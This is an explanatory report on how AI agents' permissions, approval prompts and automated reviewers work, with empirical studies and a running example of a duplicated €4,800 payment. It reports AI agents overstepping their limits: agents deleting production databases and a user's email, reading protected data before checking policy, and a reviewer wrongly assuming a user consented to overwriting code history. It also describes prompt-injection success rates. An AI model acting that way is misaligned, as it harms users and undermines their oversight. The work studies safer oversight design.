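The display of an agent's permissions should come directly from the settings that the system enforces. If the model writes the summary instead, it can contain errors, like anything else the model writes. Even accurate settings can mislead if the display covers one tool at a time. For example, the payment software may have a limit of €5,000 per payment, but the agent can exceed it if its browser can reach the bank's website.

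Many practitioners want more control and visibility than current products offer. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56% asked for finer control over permissions or resources, and 46% wanted to see what the agent had accessed. One interviewee wanted a permanent place to check which permissions were active. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and also found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. But a demand for information is weak evidence that people will use it. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42% said they sometimes stopped reading an agent's reasoning early or skipped it because of time, fatigue or too much information. People could skip a display that lists 80 permissions for the same reasons.

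### Which settings the system enforces

Users can set an agent's authority in several ways. These may look equally binding on the screen, but they differ in whether software outside the model checks the agent's actions.

| Setting | Example | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The agent can open only the invoices folder | The operating system or the connected service |
| Mode | "Read only", "ask before changes" or "run without asking" | The agent program, if it checks each tool call |
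| Allow-rule | "Always allow payments to this supplier" | The agent program, which compares each call with the rule |
| Written policy | A page of company rules on payments | Usually the model alone, unless software translates the policy into checks |
| Plain instruction | "Ask me before anything over €1,000" | The model alone |

Most products combine several of these. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 59 papers and the public documentation of 21 production systems as of April 2026. Sixteen systems offered scopes, 15 offered approval prompts and 14 let users write policies. Formal policies can give strong guarantees but are too difficult for most people to write, so products usually let users write them in everyday language and rely on the model to follow them. Wang and colleagues consider this no better than "asking the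 agent to promise to behave".

A written rule seems to help agents stay within their permissions. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that arrange care for simulated patients and can look up a written rule on when they need consent. Agents that read the rule acted without the required permission in 29% of runs, compared with 39% for agents that did not read it. The comparison is observational, and agents that look up rules may be more careful in other ways. Even if reading the rule caused the whole difference, it would have prevented only about a quarter of the incidents.

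Agents can also consult a policy too late to keep them from reading the data it protects. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents in simulated companies, found that two models, Neon and Carbon, read protected data before or while looking up the policy in about 46% of runs. Judgement was less of a problem. When the four strongest configurations gathered enough evidence before acting, they decided correctly in at least 97% of cases where the action was forbidden. Those agents chose to gather the evidence, so forcing every agent to check first might not produce the same accuracy. But a developer can remove the timing problem by having the file system check the policy before it opens a file.

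Software can translate an everyday rule into an enforced one, with some errors. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a program that uses a model to sort tools by consequence, such as spending or deleting, and applies the user's rule to each category. In a simulation with 120 tools, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The program judged each tool by its name, description and expected inputs, so it could not distinguish harmless uses of a tool from risky ones. If a manager selects "never delete" on such a system, it will block the tools it classifies as deleting, but it may miss others, and the setting doesn't show this.

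### How allow-rules drift

An allow-rule lets the agent repeat a type of action without asking. People often create one in the middle of a task by clicking "always allow" or "don't ask again" on a prompt. The office manager might allow payments to one supplier in March, then to all listed suppliers on a busy day in April. Each click widens the agent's authority until the manager finds the setting and changes it back.

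Wang and colleagues found that only two of 21 systems, OpenClaw and Cursor (through its administrator policy), supported any narrowing of an agent's authority. OpenClaw was also the agent that deleted Yue's email, so this feature is of little use to someone who relies on an instruction instead. They also describe a July 2025 incident in which the coding agent Replit deleted a production database, which they trace to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task.

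Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the coding agent's command-line version had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. It reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python. A rule that allows Python is broader than it looks, because a Python program can delete files, send data over the internet or start other programs.

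Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, nearly half of users had in effect allowed everything, and in the second, about a quarter had. The company puts the growth at roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. It reports that 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode. These users are mostly programmers, and some work in isolated environments where bypassing checks may be reasonable, so the rates may not apply to offices.

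Anthropic published the figures, together with a trial of approval prompts, to explain why it was making an automated reviewer the default. An automated reviewer is a model or rule set that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. In auto mode, which uses this reviewer, the software ignores allow-rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. An authority display would need to show these rules too, or the manager could unknowingly widen the agent's authority by changing modes.

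### People choosing permissions

Clear permissions do little good if users don't read them, and research on phones found that most users didn't. Android once listed an app's permissions before installation and let the user cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported an online survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25. In both, only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during installation, and only 3% of the survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. Egelman (2012), a co-author, reported in a presentation that 42% of the laboratory participants did not know the permissions existed.

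The Android list was complete when the user saw it, but an agent decides during a task which data and tools it will use, so the user has to judge requests that nobody could have listed at the start. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to decide what a hypothetical assistant could share with services such as a travel booking tool. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task did not require, and the researchers warned participants that the agent or its tools might collect too much.

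None of the participants gave the right permissions throughout, and sharing too much was far more common than sharing too little. When people thought unneeded data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. Even when they recognised that it was unneeded, they shared it about 38% of the time. A better explanation of what the task requires would therefore fix only part of the problem. People were more cautious with obviously sensitive data, withholding social security numbers about 46% of the time even when the task needed them.

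Wu and colleagues also built a system that predicted people's choices with 85.1% accuracy. Such a system could greatly reduce the number of questions an agent asks. But the accuracy figure measures how often the system matched people's choices, not how often it gave the agent only the data it needed. The choices were also hypothetical, and the researchers decided which data counted as necessary, so the study is better evidence of which way people err than of how often they would err with their own data.

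### A simulated day of 18 actions

People might choose better if they set rules calmly in advance instead of answering questions during a task. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Participants supervised a simulated assistant for one day as it sorted email, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans.

Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for these tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond the tasks. The assistant tried to call the airport, add travel insurance, permanently delete an old timesheet, read bank transactions, post publicly about the trip, buy a $25 lounge pass and read private messages. Everyone saw the same descriptions of the actions, but the three groups had different ways of controlling them:

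- **Approving every action.** 34 participants allowed or denied all 18 actions one by one.
- **Automated review.** A model allowed 8 actions and referred the other 10, including all seven cases of overreach, to the 44 participants in this group. Yan had generated its decisions beforehand, so they were the same for everyone.
- **Own rules.** 35 participants first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

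| | Approving every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules led to fewer prompts than approving every action, but did not reliably reduce the total time.

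The rules left most decisions to prompts, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "automatically" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group (seven for each of 35 people), "never" rules blocked 31 and "automatically" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Participants had therefore explicitly approved about 90% of the overreach actions that went ahead.

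So the weakness was mainly in how people answered the prompts. If they had refused prompts as often as the group asked to approve every action, they would have blocked about 150 of the 245 actions (61%), slightly more than that group did. Selection could explain part of the difference, but not all of it. Anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, which left a more permissive group to answer. But at least 19 of the 35 people with their own rules (54%) let the assistant buy the lounge pass, compared with 11 of the 34 asked to approve every action (32%).

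The broad categories gave people a good reason to choose "ask". "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride along with the lounge pass, and "automatically" would have allowed both. For private information, "never" would have blocked only overreach, but participants could not have known this because they wrote the rules before seeing the day's actions. In that category, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", 10 chose "never" and 2 chose "automatically". If everyone had chosen "never" for this one category, the group would have blocked 133 of the 245 actions, or 54%, about as many as with automated review.

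Before the simulation, everyone answered questions about similar examples, and some people later approved actions like those they had said they would never allow. In 56 cases, a person had answered "never" to the matching example but had an "ask" rule for the category. The person approved the action in 24 of those cases. They may have reasonably changed their minds once the details were clear, or they may have been careless.

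Yan says the study cannot explain why people with their own rules approved more prompts, since it compared only the actions that their "ask" rules sent back to them. It also cannot show that writing rules oneself weakens protection, because the three designs also differed in when people made decisions and how much each decision covered. People may have often chosen "ask" because they wanted to decide case by case, or because they lacked more specific rules. All three groups completed most of the necessary actions, but Yan had not set a margin for treating them as equivalent, so doesn't claim that they were.

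The simulation lasted about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires, and involved no real money or personal data, so the results may not apply to long-term use or experienced users. Yan also added participants to the own-rules group after random assignment had ended. Among the 94 people originally assigned at random, the gap between the own-rules group and the group that approved every action was similar, at 25.0 points, but only 16 of the 94 had written their own rules.

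Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, even though one group blocked far less overreach than the others. Asking staff whether they feel in control of an agent would therefore miss this kind of difference.

Yan suggests that interfaces show people examples of the actions an "ask" rule will require them to approve. Interfaces could also use repeated approvals to propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as always allowing messages to one recipient. Salerno and colleagues are more cautious about learning from approvals, because people may click "allow" out of fatigue or time pressure. A third of their respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. Asking the user to confirm a proposed rule gives some protection, but the user may approve that prompt carelessly too. A manager who had approved the same supplier's invoices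 every month would probably accept a rule that always allowed payments to that supplier, and the second €4,800 payment would then go out without a prompt.

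## Asking a person before a consequential action

Most of the rules in Yan's simulation sent the decision back to an approval prompt, and people then usually approved the overreach.

When an agent requests an action, the software must classify the action, pause the agent, describe the action to a person and collect a decision. It must then apply the decision to exactly the action it described and record what happened. Any of these steps can fail even when the others work.

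### From request to record

How the software classifies an action determines whether a person is asked to approve it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which coding agents help scientists run computing jobs. The agents may edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they need approval to write anywhere else in the home directory, because changing certain settings files there could widen their own permissions. A rule that treated all file edits as harmless would let the agents make those changes without approval. Misclassification is hard to notice because an action wrongly treated as routine never produces a prompt.

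Pausing for approval delays work, and people look for ways around it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex responded to frequent stops by giving it full access or writing very broad rules. Inside OpenAI, a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". A pause can also leave the agent free to take related actions. If the office agent emails the supplier to confirm a payment while the manager is still deciding whether to approve the payment, a refusal comes too late to stop the false confirmation.

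The description fails if it is vague, if it omits the fact that matters, or if the agent slants it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, says the company hides the agent's messages from its automated reviewer so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. People need the same protection, so the software should build the description from the tool call itself, using the amount and account number that will go to the bank.

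A confirmation dialogue can fail to capture the intended person's decision for mundane reasons. Someone typing a message may press Enter just as the dialogue appears and answer it by accident, or a colleague at the same desk may answer instead. If nobody answers, the software should treat the silence as a refusal.

The action that runs can differ from the one the person approved, even without an attacker. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, set up a code project in which saving changes also triggered a script that added other modified files to the save. In 9 of 20 runs, the approved command ran exactly as written but saved a file that the approval had not covered. Wang built the project to provoke this, so the rate is weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary projects.

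The EU payment rules in *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* offer a partial remedy. The payer must be able to see the amount and the payee, and the code that authorises the payment is specific to both. A code for €4,800 to one supplier therefore can't authorise €9,600 or a payment to someone else. Agent software can likewise tie each approval to the exact details of one tool call and ask again if any of them change. This alone would not prevent the double payment, because the manager could validly approve each of two identical transfers.

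Finally, the log should record the text on the screen as well as the click, so that an auditor can tell a manager who ignored a warning about a duplicate from one who never received it.

### One prompt, rewritten

Suppose the office agent has paid the €4,800 invoice and is about to pay the reminder. A vague prompt might look like this:

> Invoice agent wants to use payments.transfer. Allow?
>
> [Allow] [Always allow] [Deny]

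The manager learns the name of a tool. A better prompt states the object, effect, recipient and reversibility:

> **Pay €4,800 to Northgate Paper for invoice 2231?**
>
> Effect: €4,800 leaves the main company account today.
>
> Recipient: Northgate Paper, account ending 0417, on your supplier list.
>
> Undo: The agent cannot recall this payment. You would have to ask for a refund.
>
> **Earlier payment: €4,800 to Northgate Paper for invoice 2231, today at 10:42.**
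>
> [Pay €4,800 again] [Don't pay]

The last line of text is the most likely to prevent the duplicate payment. Everything above it is accurate but would have been equally accurate for the first payment, so a manager who read it carefully could still approve the second. The software can find the earlier payment by searching the company's records for the invoice number, even if the model hasn't detected the duplicate.

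The new prompt also has no "Always allow" button, so answering it can't widen the agent's authority. It takes longer to read than the old prompt, which is reasonable for six payments a week but would be impractical for hundreds of file edits.

### Why people stop reading

Even careful people can become habituated to prompts, because experience teaches them to approve without reading. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 concerns a dangerous action. Someone who approves everything unread is right 999 times, saves a few seconds each time, and may not hear about the one mistake until much later.

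Web browser designers faced this problem before agent designers did. *You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt*, guidance from Chromium, the open-source project on which Google Chrome is based, warns that browsers can overload people as more websites request more capabilities. It adds that people may answer badly even when they read a prompt, because it interrupts another task, often names a technical capability instead of its purpose, and has little room to explain the risk.

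Showing fewer prompts should help people who have stopped looking at them because of habituation, but it won't help people who don't understand the question. The Android findings on installation permissions are consistent with either problem.

Chromium's developers found that people often decide rationally about access to cameras, microphones, location and notifications, where both the use and the possible abuse are obvious. They suggest testing whether a question is useful by checking that some people would reasonably allow the request and others would reasonably refuse it. "Pay Northgate Paper €4,800 again?" passes this test, because a company might owe a second instalment. A request to run a line of Python fails it for most office managers, because they have no basis for answering either way.

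Coding agents often ask for permission to act. *Aegis OS* (2026) analyses records of 52 real coding sessions containing 28,087 tool calls. Even with allow-rules for routine edits and commands, 28.5% of the calls would trigger a prompt, for a total of 8,016 prompts, or about 154 per session.

### 1,053 testers, one dangerous command each

In August 2026, Anthropic published the most direct measurement of whether people catch dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

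The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated reviewer, the model behind Claude Code's auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only 6 commands that the reviewer allowed.

The remaining counts can be calculated from these figures. If the reviewer blocked 937 commands and the person approved 800 of those, both blocked the other 137. Subtracting the 6 commands that only people blocked from the 143 they blocked in total also gives 137. Neither blocked the remaining 110 commands (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

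| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command ran only when both the person and the reviewer allowed it, they would have stopped 943 commands (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. Adding the person would have stopped six more commands, but a person would have had to answer every prompt.

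The gain is smaller than the testers' own catch rate would suggest, because they caught a smaller share of the commands that got past the reviewer, where a second check was needed. They blocked 6 of those 116 commands, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands the reviewer blocked. If they had been equally likely to block any command, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Perhaps the commands the reviewer missed also looked more innocent to people.

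People also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Habituation is the natural explanation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the command, and testers who had answered 50 prompts by then may have already been quicker to click through them.

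However, habituation within the session can't be the main problem, because about 83% of people approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have brought the habit from their daily work, not understood the command, or not cared. Cutting the number of prompts might bring the share who don't approve it back to 17%, but people would still approve about five out of six dangerous commands.

The trial's biggest weakness is that the testers may not have cared, since they weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Approving a destructive command in a disposable environment may be sensible, and the same person might have refused it on a real company database. But people would have to catch more than six times as many commands to match the reviewer, and higher stakes probably wouldn't close the whole gap.

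The vendor also ran the trial itself, published it to justify a product decision, and used commands whose danger was clear from the text. The published results cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how many safe ones people or the reviewer would have blocked, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Overblocking is a less serious concern because Anthropic found, in an earlier test of 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, that the reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions.

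### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of these sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

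This evidence is weaker than the trial's because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the pipeline flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones (6.3 / 2.4), the two modes would have had the same rate of serious harm per session. Auto-mode sessions could be flagged more often if they run longer and so contain more to flag. If the pipeline flagged them less often than manual ones, auto mode's real advantage would be larger than it appears.

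Users also chose their own modes. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, so people who follow that advice will have more manual sessions in which a mistake could do serious damage. The grader was a model too, and it may overlook the same kinds of harm as the reviewer. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, but these problems apply at every level.

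### Which actions should reach a person

If people catch few errors and tire of being asked, the questions should go where a catch is worth most. A rough estimate of what a prompt is worth is

P(action is wrong) × P(person refuses it, given that it is wrong) × damage prevented,

minus the cost of the person's time and of any needless refusals. Suppose that 1% of the office agent's payments are wrong and that the manager catches only 14% of the wrong ones. A prompt before a €4,800 payment is then worth 0.01 × 0.14 × €4,800, or about €6.70, if the money would otherwise be lost. The same prompt before a file change that costs €2 to repair is worth less than a cent. Even an inattentive manager should see the first prompt, and even an attentive one shouldn't see the second.

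Reversibility enters through the damage. If the supplier promptly refunds a double payment, the company loses some time and goodwill instead of €4,800. For the office agent, sorting might look like this:

| Action | If it is wrong | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice; draft an email | Nothing outside the agent's workspace changes | Runs it |
| Rename a file in the invoices folder | The manager can change it back | Runs it and logs it |
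| Email a supplier | The agent can correct the message but not unsend it | Asks once for the whole batch |
| Pay a listed supplier | The company needs a refund | Asks, with full details |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Every later payment may go to a fraudster | Asks, and requires a phone call to the supplier |

It is easy to misjudge whether an action can be reversed. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) mentions an incident in which a coding agent erased the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with a backup stored on the same volume. Anyone who had classed the deletion as reversible because a backup existed would have been wrong.

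Products already sort actions in roughly this way, although they draw the line in different places. In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project without even an automated check, because developers can inspect and undo the edits through version control. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs by default with network access off, in a sandbox that the operating system enforces and that usually covers the current workspace. A separate approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. In PegasusAI Studio's default mode, submitting a computing job always requires approval, even if the user has turned off confirmations for routine commands.

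Some code review now uses the same sorting. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer can now approve some changes that maintainers make to PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The reviewer is modelled on a Meta system that automatically accepts low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a model's review.

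An agent can also ask less often by requesting approval for a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people engage more with plans, though it doesn't show that they catch more errors. Users often reject a plan because they want something done differently, and a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does.

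A plan can also reveal the double payment, because it lists both transfers together instead of in two prompts an hour apart. The manager could also tick the invoices to pay. Chromium recommends this kind of picker because choosing is already part of the task, so it doesn't feel like an extra security step. The approval should cover only the ticked payments, and anything else the agent tries should trigger a new prompt, since agents can depart from their plans.

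*Aegis OS* asks for approval at the end of the task instead. Its agents work on a separate copy of the files, and the user approves the changes once, before they reach the originals. In 50 constructed tasks of 30 tool calls each, this meant one prompt per task. The approach suits file changes because software can hold them back, and the office agent could similarly prepare a batch of payments without sending them. But a single approval request covering thirty steps is useful only if the person can see their combined effect.

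### When to interrupt a long task

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treated the timing of checks as a calculation. They first watched eight people supervise agents. The participants commonly looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps from the beginning to find the error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. A late check therefore means more searching and repeated work, but every extra check takes time even when nothing is wrong.

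Their model chooses the checkpoints that minimise the total expected time. A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, that an error spoils every later step, and that the agent makes no new errors when it repeats them. If the person checks only at the end of n steps, the agent must redo on average

n − (p + p² + … + pⁿ)

steps. With ten steps and 90% accuracy per step, that is 4.1 steps. A second check halfway through reduces it to 2.6. If a step takes ten seconds, the halfway check saves 15 seconds of repeated work, plus some searching. At 99% accuracy the averages are 0.5 and 0.3 steps, and the saving shrinks to about 2.4 seconds, which may be less than it takes to read the screen.

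The researchers tested their checkpoints with 48 participants, who supervised simulated agents as they filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checks at the calculated points, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with one check at the end. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks. Time fell by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it came late.

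The agent made a mistake in every task in the time comparison, so the 13.5% figure applies only to tasks that go wrong. By the study's accuracy figures, about a third of tasks would have gone right, and the extra checks would only have added time to those. That share would be larger with more accurate agents.

The model also measured losses only in time, but the agent in the office can't simply redo a payment. The most important check therefore comes immediately before the first transfer, wherever that falls in the sequence and however accurate the agent is. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions. Their results are more useful for deciding how often to check the reversible work between those checkpoints.

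### The dispute over automated reviewers

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's main individual and team plans have started in auto mode, and later versions extended this to other plans. In this mode, a fast filter checks each action that the standing rules don't already allow. If the filter flags an action, a slower stage reasons about it before deciding. If that stage blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops and prompts the user.

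OpenAI's version for Codex reviews only actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the sandbox and its limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval, but they went to the reviewer instead, which approved 713. The agent found another way forward in four of the seven refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

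Automated reviewers are useful in practice because they don't get tired, whereas people often click through approval prompts or turn them off. They can also make the remaining prompts more informative. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and that the reviewer blocks 83% of those and 0.4% of the rest, the rates Anthropic reported in March. It would block about 48 actions, of which roughly 8 would be dangerous. Someone asked to review only those 48 would find danger in one prompt out of six instead of one in 1,000, and would have much more reason to read them. However, that person would not see the two or so dangerous actions that the reviewer missed.

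An approval rate doesn't show whether this works. Anthropic treats its users' 97% approval rate as a sign of reflexive clicking, while OpenAI lists its reviewer's 99.1% rate as evidence of usability. As with the office manager's 96 approvals, neither figure shows how many of the approvals were mistakes.

The Codex results are better evidence than Anthropic's that automated review reduces prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. In the Codex results, automated review cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 19.0% to 5.8%. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attack attempts on each of three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to prevent.

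Software developer Simon Willison, writing on *Simon Willison's Weblog* the day after the announcement, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But Willison points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation, especially on prompt injection. For instance, a malicious software package could pose as a routine step in a project's test instructions. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which makes the outcome depend less on anyone's judgement.

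An independent test in November 2026 gave much worse results than Anthropic's trial. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. An answer key for each task defined which items the agent was allowed to change. The agents' permission reviewers approved 54% (Claude Code), 93% (Codex) and 80% (Qwen Code) of the forbidden actions. No reviewer's blocking rate differed detectably between forbidden and permitted actions. Claude Code's reviewer, for example, blocked 11 of 24 forbidden actions and 19 of 52 permitted ones.

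The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of wrong action. Anthropic's testers saw commands that were obviously dangerous. In the November test, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that the user wanted followed but that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For instance, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying that colleagues' files were off limits. When the researchers repeated the test, Codex's reviewer missed 77 of 84 forbidden actions, and a stronger model did no better, missing 82.

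The reviewers did much better when the researchers added a sentence to each request saying what the agent could change. They missed 8% to 26% of the same forbidden actions and blocked fewer permitted ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence, none attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs. These figures are close to a best case because the researchers took the sentences from the answer key, which an office manager would not have. The benchmark deliberately left requests ambiguous, so the original miss rates may be higher than in ordinary work.

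Like the actions in the November test, the office agent's second payment doesn't look dangerous. To recognise the mistake, a reviewer would need to know that each invoice should be paid only once and to see the earlier payment. Anthropic chose not to show Claude Code's reviewer the results of tool calls, partly to keep malicious text away from it, so it might see the earlier transfer request but not whether the bank had completed it.

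The strongest part of the objection that people lose consent when a model approves for them is that a reviewer's estimate of what the user would want isn't the same as permission. Anthropic found this weakness when it tested the reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

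It is less certain that people would lose knowledge by seeing fewer prompts. A manager who sees three prompts in 10,000 actions will be poorly prepared to answer them, as Bainbridge's plant operators were, but people don't learn from prompts they don't read. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if they review the changes much more carefully than the testers in Anthropic's trial did, and the trial provides no evidence on how well careful reviewers do.

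Responsibility is harder to assign when the automated reviewer is on by default. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) describes having chosen auto mode months earlier, knowing what it did and accepting the blame if it went wrong, but notes that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. Manual approval, however, can make someone answerable for the 150th prompt of the day, which hardly anyone would have read properly. At a minimum, the log should show whether a person or a model approved each action and what information they had. If it records only "approved", the company can't tell whether the manager or the automated reviewer approved the second €4,800.

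## Helping people check what the agent did

Both payments of €4,800 have left the account by the time the office manager gets back from lunch. An approval prompt can no longer help, but the manager can still ask for a refund and correct the email to the supplier after noticing the duplicate. Whether the manager notices it depends on what the agent's software shows and how the manager reads it.

### Six kinds of material

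Agent products give people up to six kinds of material for checking what the agent did. One is the action trace, a record of the agent's steps that the software shows to a person.

| Material | Error it can reveal | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Live view of the agent at work | The agent opens the reminder and starts a new payment | Anything that happens while the manager looks away; the agent's reasons |
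| Action trace | Two transfers with the same invoice number | The two lines that matter, among dozens of routine ones |
| Agent's summary | Seven payments, if the manager expected six | Mistakes the agent hasn't noticed |
| List of changes | A new payment or an altered supplier record | Whether the change was right; anything outside the system it covers |
| Test results | A broken rule, such as a total above the weekly limit | Every mistake that nobody wrote a test for |
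| Links to evidence | An account number that differs from the one on the invoice | Evidence the agent never looked at |

The trace is the most complete of these and the most tiring to read. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 recordings of agents doing tasks on the web and marked the steps a person would need to see to verify the answer. The agents took about 12 steps per task, and only about 3 of them were evidence. The rest were mostly scrolling, loading pages and failed attempts. Traces also list steps in the order they happened, and *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that this leaves users to work out how each step relates to the job they delegated.

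Links are shorter but can lose the context. If an agent filtered flats by city and sorted them by price, its link may open an unfiltered page, and the user has to repeat the search. Zhang, Hwang and Nam's system, HANSEL, reopens the important pages with the filters and search terms in place and highlights the evidence. A user who sees that the agent searched the wrong city can correct it on that page.

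In a test with 14 participants, HANSEL reduced the time and effort of checking. The comparison covered only tasks that participants completed correctly, so it doesn't show whether HANSEL helped them catch more errors. The model that HANSEL uses to choose pages also missed about one in seven of those that the researchers had marked as necessary. For the office manager, the missing page could be the one that shows the first payment.

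Test results are persuasive because they seem independent of the agent. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) constructed 500 counterexamples by changing how programs behaved without breaking any existing test. One change made a program accept answers that resembled the right one, although the documentation required an exact match, so the program's scores no longer meant the same thing. Because the researchers designed the changes to pass the existing tests, the counterexamples show that tests can miss such changes, but not how often they do.

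The proposed remedy is a second model, called a monitor, which picks out the agent's important decisions and links each one to evidence the user can check. Organising the evidence around behaviours, instead of giving the monitor the raw material, improved its findings with most of the eight models tested. The experiments scored the monitors against answer keys, so they don't show whether users would make better decisions with a monitor's help.

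### What the agent's own report leaves out

Many people check the summary and little else. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers said they relied more on spot checks and rules of thumb than on full reviews.

An agent writes its summary with the same understanding it had when it acted, so any misunderstanding carries over into the summary. The office agent mistook the reminder for a new invoice when it made the payment, and it will make the same mistake when it reports that it paid seven invoices. The agent is reporting honestly, but nothing in the report shows that it made a mistake.

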